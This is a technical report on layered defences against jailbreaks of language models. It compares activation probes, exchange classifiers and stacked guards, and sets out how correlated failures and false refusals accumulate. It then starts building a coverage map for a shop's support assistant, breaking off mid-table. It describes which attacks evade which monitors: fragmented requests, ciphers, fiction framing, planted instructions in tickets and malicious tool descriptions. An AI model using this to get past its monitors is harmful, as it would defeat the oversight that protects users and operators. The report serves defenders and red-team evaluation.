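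Probes take little compute to run because the model has already computed the activations. A probe that reads all 46 layers of a model, with 4,096 activations per layer, needs 188,416 weights. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token, or about 377,000 operations for the whole probe. A small external classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

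### What the probe added in Anthropic's tests

Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers sought information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than a very small external classifier and almost as well as one built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged more harmless science requests, so a low false positive rate on ordinary chat doesn't guarantee a low rate on scientists' requests.

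Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two external classifiers. This is probably because the probe's errors were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the two external classifiers' errors were with each other. The researchers chose the best weighting using the test data, but equal weights did nearly as well.

This comparison is fairly solid because every classifier scored the same exchanges. However, nobody had adapted those exchanges to evade the probe. Red-teamers probably wrote many of them to get past text classifiers, which would favour the probe because it works differently.

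When the probe in Anthropic's production system escalates an exchange, the system combines the probe's logit with the logit from a Haiku 4.5 classifier, giving the probe 55% of the weight. The table compares this system with an earlier cascade that used a small external classifier as the first stage.

| | Cascade without a probe | Cascade with a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Protected model | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
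| Traffic escalated | About 10% | About 5.5% |
| Production traffic refused | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| Compute, with Anthropic's older pair of classifiers as 100% | 27.8% | 3.5% |
| High-risk vulnerabilities found | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

The vulnerability counts don't establish that the probe made the system harder to break. At the earlier cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would have uncovered 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and red-teamers found one. The newer system received 25.8% of all the attempts. If the two were equally strong, the chance of it having no more than one of the six vulnerabilities would be:

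P(0 or 1 out of 6) = 0.167 + 0.348 = 0.515

Chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the newer system about half the time. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is about 0.01 to 5.1, so the newer system could be far harder to break or about five times as easy. If the true rates equalled the observed ones, red-teamers would need roughly 8 million attempts against each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

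The bounty programme also didn't measure what the strongest attackers can do. Expert red-teamers outside it attacked the cascade without a probe and found universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the target questions. Finding these jailbreaks required substantial effort and automated tools.

The compute saving is much better established because it follows from the design. The first stage used about 77% of the earlier cascade's compute, and the probe removes nearly all of that. The probe also escalates 5.5% of traffic instead of 10%, which cuts the remaining compute almost in half. The expected figure is 27.8% × 0.23 × 0.55 ≈ 3.5%, which matches the reported one. The probe didn't reduce refusals, although the two refusal rates come from different models and periods.

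### Where probes break down

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. One cause is averaging across the prompt, which can hide a short harmful passage just as it hides a suffix from a whole-prompt perplexity filter. Probes that use the highest score from any token or short run of tokens did better on long prompts and needed about the same amount of compute.

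Multi-turn conversations and unfamiliar jailbreaks remained difficult, and the improvements did little against attacks that adapted to the probe. Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade that relies on the probe when its score is very high or very low and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Flash classified about 8% of the cases, the cascade made fewer errors than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide. A cheaper setting still outperformed Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

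A probe threshold that suits one kind of text may not suit another. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a probe calibrated to flag 1% of ordinary instructions flagged 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark. The probe also separated two harmless collections with an AUC of 0.79, so it was partly detecting where a prompt came from. A defender therefore needs to calibrate a probe on their own traffic, including unusual but legitimate requests.

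### Framing, traces and trajectories

Ordinary probes learn from labelled examples of harm, but several monitors published in 2026 look for signs of the jailbreak itself. One of them, described in *Hiding in Plain Text*, tries to detect concealed framing. It passes the model's activations through a small network that produces two lists of numbers, one for the prompt's goal and one for its framing. Training gives prompts with the same goal similar goal lists, and prompts with the same framing similar framing lists. The detector, FrameShield, then learns the framing of about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags any prompt that deviates from it more than 95% of those prompts do.

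The stronger version of FrameShield was 74% to 94% accurate on eight open models, compared with 59% to 75% for JBShield, another activation-based detector. But it only partly separates goal from framing. In Llama 3, framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing numbers, and the goal explained 18%. A 5% false positive rate is also too high for blocking, and a novelist with an original premise may well frame a request unusually.

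In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) examined every layer of eight open models. They compressed each layer's activations into 20 numbers per prompt and trained a simple classifier on them. The classifier could separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts even in early layers, including in models without safety training.

They then used these traces to disrupt attacks. If the classifier gave a layer's activations more than a 70% chance of coming from a jailbreak, the system skipped that layer. They tried this on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training disabled. The method stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks but disrupted the answers to 6 of 100 harmless prompts. Most of the jailbreaks that still worked used a persona or role-play. The researchers didn't report how many of the 100 succeeded without the intervention, so some of the 78 might have failed anyway. They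 also didn't test machine-optimised attacks.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a third method, MTK, which follows a prompt from layer to layer. MTK compares each new prompt with 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At each layer, it ranks all the references by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt, then records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless ones. A harmless prompt stays close to other harmless prompts throughout, while a jailbreak tends to start near the harmful ones and move towards the harmless ones in later layers. MTK learns the normal pattern from harmless prompts and flags deviations, so it needs no examples of jailbreaks.

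MTK had an average AUC of 0.94 across four open models and ten attacks. Zhang and colleagues also found that single-layer detectors catch far fewer attacks once an attacker adapts to them. MTK held up better, though the researchers acknowledge that a stronger attack might defeat it.

Strict false positive limits are a more immediate problem. MTK caught 93% of GCG attacks when allowed to flag 5% of harmless prompts, 74% at 1%, and only 19% at 0.1%, the rate at which Anthropic calibrates its classifiers. MTK is therefore better suited to escalating requests than to blocking them. Anthropic's probe did much better at that rate on a different test, probably because it covered a narrower subject and was trained on many harmful examples.

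A monitor that reads activations still needs the conversation history. *NeuroFilter* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that handle private data. The monitor measures how far the activations move from one turn to the next, because a probe on single turns can miss a gradual drift. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) examines gradient-based detectors and similarly concludes that a detector has to consider the whole dialogue, including any retrieved documents.

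### Which attacks lose their detector

Losing access to the model's activations matters most for attacks the model has to interpret before their meaning is clear, because the rule for assigning layers would often make a probe the primary layer against them.

The results from Zhang and colleagues allow a rough comparison by category. SelfDefend, which has a GPT model judge the text of the prompt, was the strongest of the seven existing detectors they tested. These AUCs are averages over the four protected models:

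| Attack | MTK (activations) | SelfDefend (prompt text) |
|---|---|---|
| JailJudge (prompts from a benchmark for jailbreak judges) | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| DrAttack (request in fragments) | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| PAP (persuasion) | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| TAP (model-written rewrites) | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| PAIR (model-written rewrites) | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Zulu translation | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| IJP (jailbreaks shared online) | 0.93 | 0.89 |
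| GCG (machine-made suffix) | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| AutoDAN (evolved role-play) | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| SAA (template with an optimised suffix) | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Reading the model's activations made little difference for suffixes and familiar role-play, a moderate difference for persuasion and fluent rewrites, and a large difference for fragmented requests. SelfDefend also flagged 55% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, compared with 2% for MTK, whose reference set included some prompts of that kind. Adding similar examples to SelfDefend's training data lowered its rate to 26%.

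These figures probably overstate the total loss, because SelfDefend doesn't check the answer. They also come from older, smaller models. Together with the earlier results, they suggest the following losses:

| Attack | What the defender loses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in fragments, code words, invented ciphers | The main detector | Exchange classifier, often only after the answer has begun |
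| Harmful goals in fluent fiction or persuasion | The main early detector | Output or exchange classifier |
| Known personas, standard encodings, odd characters, suffixes, less-used languages | A backup | Preprocessing and input classifier |
| Gradual escalation and tasks split within one conversation | A backup | Whole-conversation classifier or sequential monitor |
| Planted instructions | A possible backup | Planning before reading documents, and action checks |
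| Planted falsehoods | Probably nothing | Control over documents, and independent facts |
| False claims of permission | Nothing | Account records |
| Tasks split across sessions or accounts | Nothing | Account-level monitoring and clustering |

The entries for code words and invented ciphers are inferences. A model that answers in code must have connected the code words with their real meanings, so its activations probably reflect the real topic, but none of these experiments measures that separately.

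The entry for false permission is more certain, because the same prompt produces the same activations whether or not the sender has permission. The entry for tasks split across sessions is similarly certain, because the activations in one session contain no trace of what the user asked in another. The entry for planted falsehoods is less certain, but a model with no reason to doubt a supplier's new bank details will presumably process false ones the same way as genuine ones.

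A perplexity filter can still catch machine-made suffixes when no monitor reads the model's hidden states, because a defender can calculate perplexity with any open model. The result will usually be good enough to recognise gibberish. *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) nevertheless classifies perplexity filters as white-box methods, which need knowledge of the model's internals.

### Who can't read the activations

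Customers of closed models are the main group without access to hidden states. People who rent an open-weight model from a hosting service also lack access if the service returns only text.

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a system for stopping agents from leaking passwords and other credentials. On open models, a detector examines the activations and can stop the agent before it writes anything. The researchers had to leave this detector out when they tested closed models. Text-based checks, such as searching the output for fake credentials planted in the agent's context, still work on closed models, but they can detect a leak only after the agent has written it.

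### Using an exchange classifier instead

An exchange classifier is the best-supported substitute for a probe, since it can catch both fragmented requests and code words. On Anthropic's fixed set of attacks, the classifier built on Haiku 4.5 did slightly better than the probe. A customer with a comparable classifier but no probe would mainly lose the extra protection from using both.

Few customers have classifiers as good as Anthropic's specially trained ones. A general guard model that a company downloads is unlikely to match them, especially on disguised requests.

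The customer also has to pay for the extra model. Screening everything with a small classifier and escalating about 10% to a larger one can reduce that cost. This cascade, without a probe, used less than a fifth of the compute of a single exchange classifier, but more than half of the reduction came from newer models and more efficient software, so copying the design alone would save less.

Checking less of the traffic is a riskier way to save. A company that checks a random tenth of its answers can expect to catch at most a tenth of the attacks that only the answer reveals. A company that checks only prompts lacks the evidence it needs to catch many fragmented requests.

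For long conversations, the substitute needs suitable training data. The detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* was trained on 98,626 conversations covering eight strategies. In one strategy, a single hostile message appears late in a harmless conversation. In another, the user discusses a subject innocently and then asks the model to turn the discussion into harmful instructions. A customer can train a detector on conversations like these without access to the protected model.

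### Reading a second model as a proxy

A customer can also run an open model on the same text and put a probe on that model's activations. This could work if both models process jailbreaks in similar ways. Encouragingly, all eight models that Kadali and Papalexakis studied showed a difference between jailbreaks and harmless prompts. They also applied patterns learned from the ordinary Llama 3.1 to the version without safety training in their layer-skipping test, but those two models are closely related. They didn't test the harder case of using Llama's activations to protect a much larger closed model.

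A proxy's biggest weakness is that it may be unable to interpret inputs that the protected model can. Zhu and colleagues found that stronger Claude models could decode ciphers that Haiku couldn't. If the open model can't decode a cipher, its activations won't reveal the hidden request, so a proxy is likely to fail on some of the attacks for which the customer most needs a replacement. Giving the proxy the protected model's answer as well as the prompt would help when the answer is in plain language. GradientCuff would also be less informative when run on a proxy, because it depends on the protected model's own tendency to refuse.

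A proxy also loses most of the compute savings. The customer must run the open model to produce the activations, which takes about as much compute as running a text classifier of the same size. Running both makes sense only if the proxy catches attacks that the exchange classifier misses, which the customer can check by testing them on the same set of attacks.

### Relying on the provider's monitor

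The provider can read the activations, and its customers may already benefit from a probe without paying for one separately. But a provider's monitor covers only the harms the provider chose. Anthropic tested its probe on weapons-related requests, and Google built its probes for cyber-attacks. Neither result shows whether a probe would work for a bank's assistant that mustn't give investment advice or a school's chatbot that mustn't write essays.

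The customer normally can't see the monitor's scores or change its threshold, and may not know whether a refusal came from the monitor or from the model. That makes it hard to measure how much protection the monitor adds. A customer who removes their own exchange classifier because the provider has a probe could let some attacks go uncaught without noticing.

Even a good monitor can fail because of the software around it. During development and red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could act as effective jailbreaks, so they recommend testing the complete system. A customer can run a modest version of this test by sending harmless requests and known attacks through the same API, region and settings as their real traffic, and repeating them whenever the provider changes the model.

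## Do the layers fail together, and how much does one more add?

A backup layer helps only if it catches attacks that the primary layer misses. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, 1% (10% × 10%) will get past both only if the layers fail independently, and the available measurements suggest that they often don't.

### How to combine two miss rates

Suppose two layers each miss a share *p* of attacks. The share that both miss is:

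P(both miss) = *p*² + φ × *p*(1 − *p*)

Here φ (phi) is the correlation between the layers' failures. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if both layers miss exactly the same attacks. With *p* = 10% and φ = 0.285, about 3.6% of attacks get past both layers (0.01 + 0.285 × 0.09 ≈ 0.036).

In a set of 1,000 attacks, the primary layer would miss 100. An independent backup would miss 10 of those, but a backup with φ = 0.285 would miss about 36. A backup that catches 90% of attacks in general would therefore catch only 64% of the ones that get past the primary layer. That is still a large benefit, and it disappears only when φ reaches 1.

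For layers with different miss rates, the formula becomes:

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + φ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Doctors face the same problem when they repeat a test. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, analysed a stool test for bowel cancer that caught 9 of 10 cancers. Two such tests would catch 99% of cancers if their misses were independent, and 96.8% if their misses had a correlation of 0.25. In the data, the repeat test missed the same cancer as the first, so it caught no additional cancers. Ten cancers are far too few to estimate the benefit of repeating the test, but the case shows how a repeat test can fail for the same reason as the first.

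*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* explains that researchers commonly assume that test results are independent because this simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers rarely report how the results depend on each other. Defenders have a similar problem, since most guardrail papers report a miss rate for each guardrail but not which attacks it missed.

### Why layers miss the same attacks

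Layers that receive the same text can lack the same evidence, and layers that share training data or a base model can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on over 99% of theirs, although the researchers knew of no direct relationship between the two. More accurate models also tended to have more correlated errors, so buying two excellent guard models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently.

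*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. A stack of safeguards usually blocks a request when any layer flags it, so one layer that recognises an attack can stop it even if most of the others miss it. Exam questions are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

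Layers also fail together because some requests are harder to block than others, whatever the safeguard. Suppose two layers each catch every attack in an easy group and half of those in a hard group, which makes up 20% of all attacks. Each layer then misses 10% of attacks overall. If their errors within the hard group are independent, both layers miss a quarter of that group, or 5% of all attacks, and the correlation between their misses across all attacks is 0.44.

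*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends layers that rely on partly independent observations, models and authority. For a jailbreak defence, that could mean combining a prompt classifier with a check on the answer and a permission system that no text can change.

### A study of seven layers

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a study from August 2026, tested whether safeguards really do fail together. It used seven:

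- a windowed perplexity filter
- a statistical check for unusual tokens
- an 8-billion-parameter guard model that checks prompts and answers
- two probes, one on an early layer of the protected model and one on a middle layer
- a system prompt that encourages refusal
- a version of SmoothLLM, which votes over altered copies of the prompt

The protected models, both from 2023, were Vicuna-7B, which has weak safety training, and Llama-2-7B-chat, which refuses much more readily. The researchers used 100 harmful tasks and a search program that had information about which safeguard was in place. The program tried a median of 720 readable prompts per task. They ran every search three times, which gave 300 attempts per configuration. An automated judge scored the answers. A human annotator who checked 618 of them counted more as harmful than the judge did, so the true success rates may be somewhat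 higher.

The researchers first attacked each safeguard separately and compared which behaviours succeeded. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of safeguards, leaving out the guard model because it blocked almost everything.

| | Vicuna | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between safeguards | 0.585 | 0.285 |
| After allowing for how easily each behaviour succeeds without safeguards | 0.171 | 0.187 |
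| Correlation between repeated attacks on the unprotected model | 0.620 | 0.304 |

On Vicuna, most of the correlation came from some behaviours being easier to elicit than others. On Llama-2, difficulty explained only about a third of it. The last row is a control that compares two attacks on the same unprotected model. Those attacks succeeded on many of the same behaviours, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. The study therefore found that the safeguards' failures were correlated, but no evidence that any particular pair shares a blind spot. The Llama-2 comparison is especially uncertain because the three estimates behind its control ranged from 0.171 to 0.504.

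Strictly speaking, these correlations also don't belong in the formula for combined misses, because the formula applies when both layers receive the same prompt, whereas the search program wrote a new one for each safeguard. The 3.6% figure therefore shows how the arithmetic works but isn't an estimate of how often a real pair would fail.

The researchers also ran the safeguards on 800 identical prompts. On Vicuna, the perplexity filter and the early probe blocked none of them, so their failures had a correlation of 1. This doesn't show that they share a weakness, because any two layers that never block anything will always fail together. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but prevented hardly any harmful answers, since the model would have refused most of those prompts anyway. A defender who wants to know whether two layers complement each other should also run the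 same prompts with no safeguard.

### What happened when the layers worked together

The researchers then attacked the assembled stack. For comparison, they used the separate tests to predict the result as the share of behaviours on which every layer had failed. All figures are percentages of behaviours on which an attack succeeded.

| Model and stack | Predicted | Measured | Strongest layer alone |
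|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, six layers without the guard model | 47.3 | 57.3 | 64.7 |
| Vicuna, all seven layers | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Llama-2, six layers without the guard model | 1.3 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| Llama-2, all seven layers | 0.3 | 0 | 1.3 |

Multiplying the six layers' separate rates on Vicuna, which assumes that the layers fail independently, would have predicted about 14%. That would have been far more misleading than the researchers' method, though their method was also too optimistic for both six-layer stacks. The six layers together did better than the strongest single layer on Vicuna, but no better on Llama-2. The researchers also tested four pairs of layers on Vicuna, and no pair did better than its stronger layer alone.

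The study attributes the difference between prediction and measurement to interactions between layers. However, its own figures suggest that luck in the searches could explain much of it. Attacks succeeded on 74% of behaviours against unprotected Vicuna, and repeated attacks had a correlation of 0.62. The share of behaviours on which two such attacks both succeed is therefore:

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.667

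If these two runs were treated as tests of two layers, the predicted success rate for a system with no safeguards would be 67%, but the measured rate was 74%. Across the four pairs, the difference ranged from 6.7 to 8.7 percentage points. Requiring six separate searches to succeed would lower the prediction further. This doesn't rule out interactions, but it gives another reason not to estimate a stack's strength from separate tests.

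With all seven layers on Llama-2, none of the 300 attempts succeeded, but the true success rate could still be above zero. When an event doesn't occur in *n* independent trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 trials. The real uncertainty is larger because the attempts covered 100 behaviours three times each, so they weren't fully independent. The result also applies only to the search method and budget used.

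The guard model alone let through 4 of 300 attempts (1.3%), while the full stack let through none. If the two were equally strong, all four successful attacks would be against the guard model alone about one time in sixteen, so this is weak evidence that the other six layers added anything. The full stack also refused all 500 harmless test prompts, so it would be useless in practice.

The guard model's strength depended heavily on the attack. The researchers repeated the tests on Vicuna with an attack in which a language model rewrote its prompts based on the replies. This attack tried only 24 candidates per behaviour but got past the guard model 19.3% of the time, compared with 3% for the original search. It did much worse than the original search against every other safeguard. The guard model probably flagged the original search's stock phrases as a jailbreak, while the rewritten requests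 looked harmless. *STACK* (2026) found that attackers can also defeat a pipeline of safeguards one component at a time.

### How much another guard added in a wider test

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, September 2026) is a broader comparison of combined defences. Luo and Han started with 19 attacks and 15 defences, then tested combinations against the five attacks they selected as representative. The main test used Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5 as the protected models. A goal counted as jailbroken if any attempt within a fixed budget succeeded, with budgets ranging from 5 to 80 attempts.

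The table shows how much of the original attack success remained with two guards in place. The middle column gives the product of the shares that remained with each guard alone. It is only a rough benchmark, because the published figures are averages over different attacks and models.

| Pair of guards | Remaining if independent | Actually remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter + Prompt Guard 2 (prompts) | 37% | 30% |
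| Perplexity filter + GPT-OSS-safeguard (prompts) | 24% | 24% |
| Prompt Guard 2 + GPT-OSS-safeguard (prompts) | 14% | 18% |
| Prompt Guard 2 + WildGuard (prompts) | 9% | 13% |
| Llama Guard 3 + WildGuard (answers) | 10% | 16% |
| WildGuard + GuardReasoner (answers) | 10% | 19% |

The perplexity filter combined well with other guards, presumably because it catches strange suffixes while they mostly catch other attacks. The pairs of language models that judge answers overlapped more. This fits the idea that a backup should use different evidence. However, the perplexity filter also reduced the quality of ordinary answers by 8.9%, compared with 0.8% for Prompt Guard 2.

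The benefit of adding guards at the same point shrank quickly. Llama Guard 3 alone reduced attack success by 67.0% and WildGuard alone by 70.8%. Together they reduced it by 83.7%. Adding GuardReasoner, which achieved a 67.2% reduction alone, raised the total to only 86.7%, removing about 18% of the remaining attack success. A fourth guard added less than one percentage point.

Adding guards at a different point helped more. Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-OSS-safeguard, both of which checked prompts, left 17.7% of the original attack success. Adding Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard to check the answers lowered this to 5.4%, a further cut of about 70%. If the failures had been independent, only 2.9% would have remained.

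Luo and Han then tested three recommended combinations on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using 250 harmless prompts that can look unsafe. Without guards, neither model refused any of them. With two guards on the prompt, 1.2% were refused, compared with 7.2% to 8.0% with the larger stacks. On GPT-5.4-mini, the larger stack without a modified prompt reduced attack success by 92.3%, compared with 90.4% for the two prompt guards, which is a small gain for about 17 extra refusals in 250 harmless prompts. The gain was bigger on Gemini, where the reduction rose from 84.8% to 96.1%.

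These results are more encouraging than those for the seven-layer stack, but the attacks were less demanding. Luo and Han chose attacks that worked well on unprotected models, so they may have missed attacks designed to get past particular guards. They also optimised each stage separately and warn that the stages could interact.

### How false refusals add up

If five layers each wrongly refuse 1% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, the combined rate is:

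1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

If five layers each refuse 1% of harmless requests, together they refuse 1% if they all refuse the same requests and 5% if their refusals never overlap. Correlation between layers therefore increases the share of attacks that every layer misses but reduces the share of harmless requests refused. For example, repeating the stool test raised false alarms from 9.9% to 13.6%, while independent tests would have raised them to 18.9%.

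A layer that detects signals the others don't may therefore catch more attacks but also cause more new false refusals. A fair comparison holds the total false positive rate constant, so if five independent layers must stay within a total of 1%, each can wrongly refuse only about 0.2% of harmless prompts. Stricter limits can greatly weaken a layer, as happened with MTK, the monitor that follows a prompt's activations through the model, so adding layers could weaken the whole system.

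The study of seven layers also measured false refusals. These are the percentages for Vicuna on two sets of harmless prompts, both chosen to be difficult:

| | 100 harmless counterparts to the harmful tasks | 400 OR-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 8 | 16 |
| Layer with the most refusals | 39 | 86 |
| Refused by at least one layer when tested separately | 60 | 90 |
| Expected if the layers refused independently | 81 | 97 |
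| Assembled stack | 83 | 99.5 |

When the researchers tested the layers separately, their refusals overlapped, as the difference between 60% and 81% shows. But the assembled stack refused another 23 prompts that no layer had refused alone, probably because the system prompt and the SmoothLLM layer both change how the model answers, and together they made it more cautious. Since these two layers can't simply be treated as filters that each flag a fixed set of requests, a defender has to measure refusals on the whole system.

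### What changes when a layer escalates

When a layer escalates a suspicious request to a second check, the system refuses the request only if both flag it. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease, gives the corresponding formulas for combining two tests. The table applies them to two layers that each miss 10% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests.

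| Rule | Correlation of errors | Attacks missed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if either layer flags | 0 | 1% | 1.99% |
| Refuse if either layer flags | 0.285 | 3.6% | 1.71% |
| Refuse only if both layers flag | 0 | 19% | 0.01% |
| Refuse only if both layers flag | 0.285 | 16.4% | 0.29% |

Escalation nearly eliminates false refusals when the layers' errors are independent, but it misses more attacks because either layer can let one through. With escalation, correlated errors reduce missed attacks but make false refusals more common, by a factor of almost 30 in this example. A second check is therefore much less useful if it reacts to the same alarming words as the first.

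The usual remedy is to make the first layer flag requests more readily. Suppose it now misses only 2% of attacks but flags 5% of harmless requests, while the second layer stays the same. If their errors are independent, the system misses 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 = 11.8% of attacks and wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. The second layer now accounts for most of the missed attacks, so it makes sense to use a stronger classifier there.

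The same approach works with five layers. If each independently escalates 1% of harmless requests, the final check receives 4.9% of them. If that check wrongly refuses 2% of the requests it receives, about 0.1% of all harmless requests are refused, rising to about 1% if it wrongly refuses 20% because escalated requests are unusually suspicious. In Anthropic's live system, which combines a probe with a classifier that tends to make different errors from the probe's, the final refusal rate was less than a hundredth of the escalation rate.

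A defender can also use both responses in one layer, refusing immediately when the score is extremely high and escalating to the final check when it is only suspicious. The final check then cannot overrule very strong evidence. The threshold for immediate refusal has to be strict, because any harmless request that scores above it gets no second check.

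## How do you build and test a coverage map for your own system?

Layers interact in ways that separate tests don't predict, so a defender can't copy a coverage map from published results. The map has to describe one particular system and record how good the evidence is for each entry. The procedure has six steps:

1. List the attack categories that can reach the system.
2. List the layers that are actually switched on, with what each one receives and what it can do.
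3. Enter a primary layer and a backup for each attack category, following the rule that the primary is the least costly layer with the necessary evidence and the backup uses different evidence.
4. Grade the evidence behind each entry.
5. Test the layers singly, together and with one removed at a time.
6. Repeat the tests after every change of model.

Four grades are enough for most purposes:

- Adaptive: people or programs that knew about the layer attacked it and could adjust after each failure.
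- Fixed: someone ran a set list of attacks against the layer.
- Argued: the layer should receive the evidence it needs, but nobody has tested it on this category.
- None: no layer receives the evidence.

A grade describes only how a defence was tested, so each entry also needs the attack success rate, the false positive rate, the number of attempts and the model version.

The way testers choose their attacks can greatly change the result. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the security nonprofit FAR.AI describes attacking four frontier models with combinations of more than 60 publicly documented techniques. It counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one subject area, such as chemical weapons. Against Grok 4.5, 1,000 randomly assembled attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks,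 while 500 attacks assembled with expert guidance produced 385. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 18 and 231. A tester who ran only the random attacks would have found that both models were vulnerable but badly underestimated how vulnerable.

Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. However, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports one that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyber-attacks, so 1,500 failures with known techniques didn't prove that the model was secure. FAR.AI published the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which was about $58 for Grok, $278 for Gemini and more than $14,200 for the two models where none was found. A figure like this belongs next to any "adaptive" grade, because a failed attack means little unless you know how hard the attackers tried.

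### A support assistant and its attackers

Suppose an online furniture shop runs a support assistant on a closed model through an API, so the shop can't access the model's hidden states. The assistant answers from help articles, suppliers' manuals and past support tickets. Its one tool refunds orders. The tool checks that the order exists and that the refund is no more than $200, then sends store credit to an email address that the model supplies.

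The shop can list the attacks that can reach this assistant by going through everyone who might influence what the model reads. Chu names six kinds of actor: the model's developer, the operator, the user, other agents, suppliers of software or models, and the environment, which includes any document the agent retrieves. The shop trusts itself and the developer, and there are no other agents. That leaves customers, software suppliers and the people who wrote the documents.

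The past tickets are easy to overlook. Customers wrote them, so an instruction to the assistant in one customer's complaint may end up in another customer's conversation weeks later.

Software suppliers matter less here because the shop wrote its own refund tool. Many agents get their tools from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data. Chu describes a compromised email server that secretly copied outgoing messages to an attacker. A malicious server can also hide instructions in its tool descriptions, which the agent reads before the user types anything. An unreviewed study that Chu cites found such instructions in 5% of the MCP servers it analysed. If the shop connects an outside tool, the map will need another row.

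These are the layers that the shop has switched on:

| Layer | What it receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Normaliser, decoder and input classifier | The customer's latest message | Block the message |
| Closed model, with its provider's safeguards | The whole conversation and the retrieved passages | Refuse |
| Output classifier | The answer, without the prompt | Withhold the answer |
| Refund cap | The order number and the amount | Reject refunds over $200 |

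The shop also keeps transcripts for 30 days, but staff open them only after a complaint. Staff can't spot attacks in transcripts they haven't opened, so the log doesn't get an entry in the coverage map.

### What the provider discloses

The closed model is the hardest layer to describe because the shop has to rely on what the provider publishes. Anthropic lists four kinds of safeguard for Claude Fable 5: classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. Anthropic is unusually specific about what the cyber classifiers should block. They sort requests into four categories, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to harmless ones such as debugging. They also block a large fraction of low-risk requests as a "safety margin", which Anthropic made wider than for earlier models.

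A customer can learn from this what the classifiers are for, but not how often they work. Anthropic's description also omits how much the offline monitoring catches and how quickly anyone acts on it.

The exclusions are more useful to the furniture shop. The cyber classifiers exclude fraud and scams that don't involve malware. Anthropic says that separate classifiers cover some of the excluded topics and that it doesn't consider others harmful, so the shop can't assume that a classifier will stop refund fraud. Anthropic also doesn't try to stop Claude from revealing its system prompt, which is a good reason not to put discount codes there.

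According to Kumari's *Explained*, OpenAI is developing classifiers that read a model's activations as it generates an answer and can interrupt the answer or block a tool call. Blocking tool calls could protect the refund tool only if the safeguard covers the shop's API traffic and is trained to detect this kind of fraud. Google DeepMind's published tests of its Gemini probes are more informative than a list of safeguards, but those probes detect cyber-attacks, and few people ask a furniture shop's assistant for help with those.

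FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that developers have described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor. Independent tests are better for choosing between models. For example, the index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and whether the refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. But the index doesn't test models with this shop's tickets and refund tool, so the provider's safeguards are graded "argued" until the shop tests them through its own account.

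### The full grid

Suppose the shop has run lists of known encodings and role-play prompts through its two classifiers, with good results, and has tested nothing else. The grid then looks like this, with a dash wherever a layer has no assignment:

| Attack | Input classifier | Closed model | Output classifier | Refund cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised requests | Primary, fixed | – | Backup, fixed | – |
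| Role-play and fiction | Primary, fixed | – | Backup, fixed | – |
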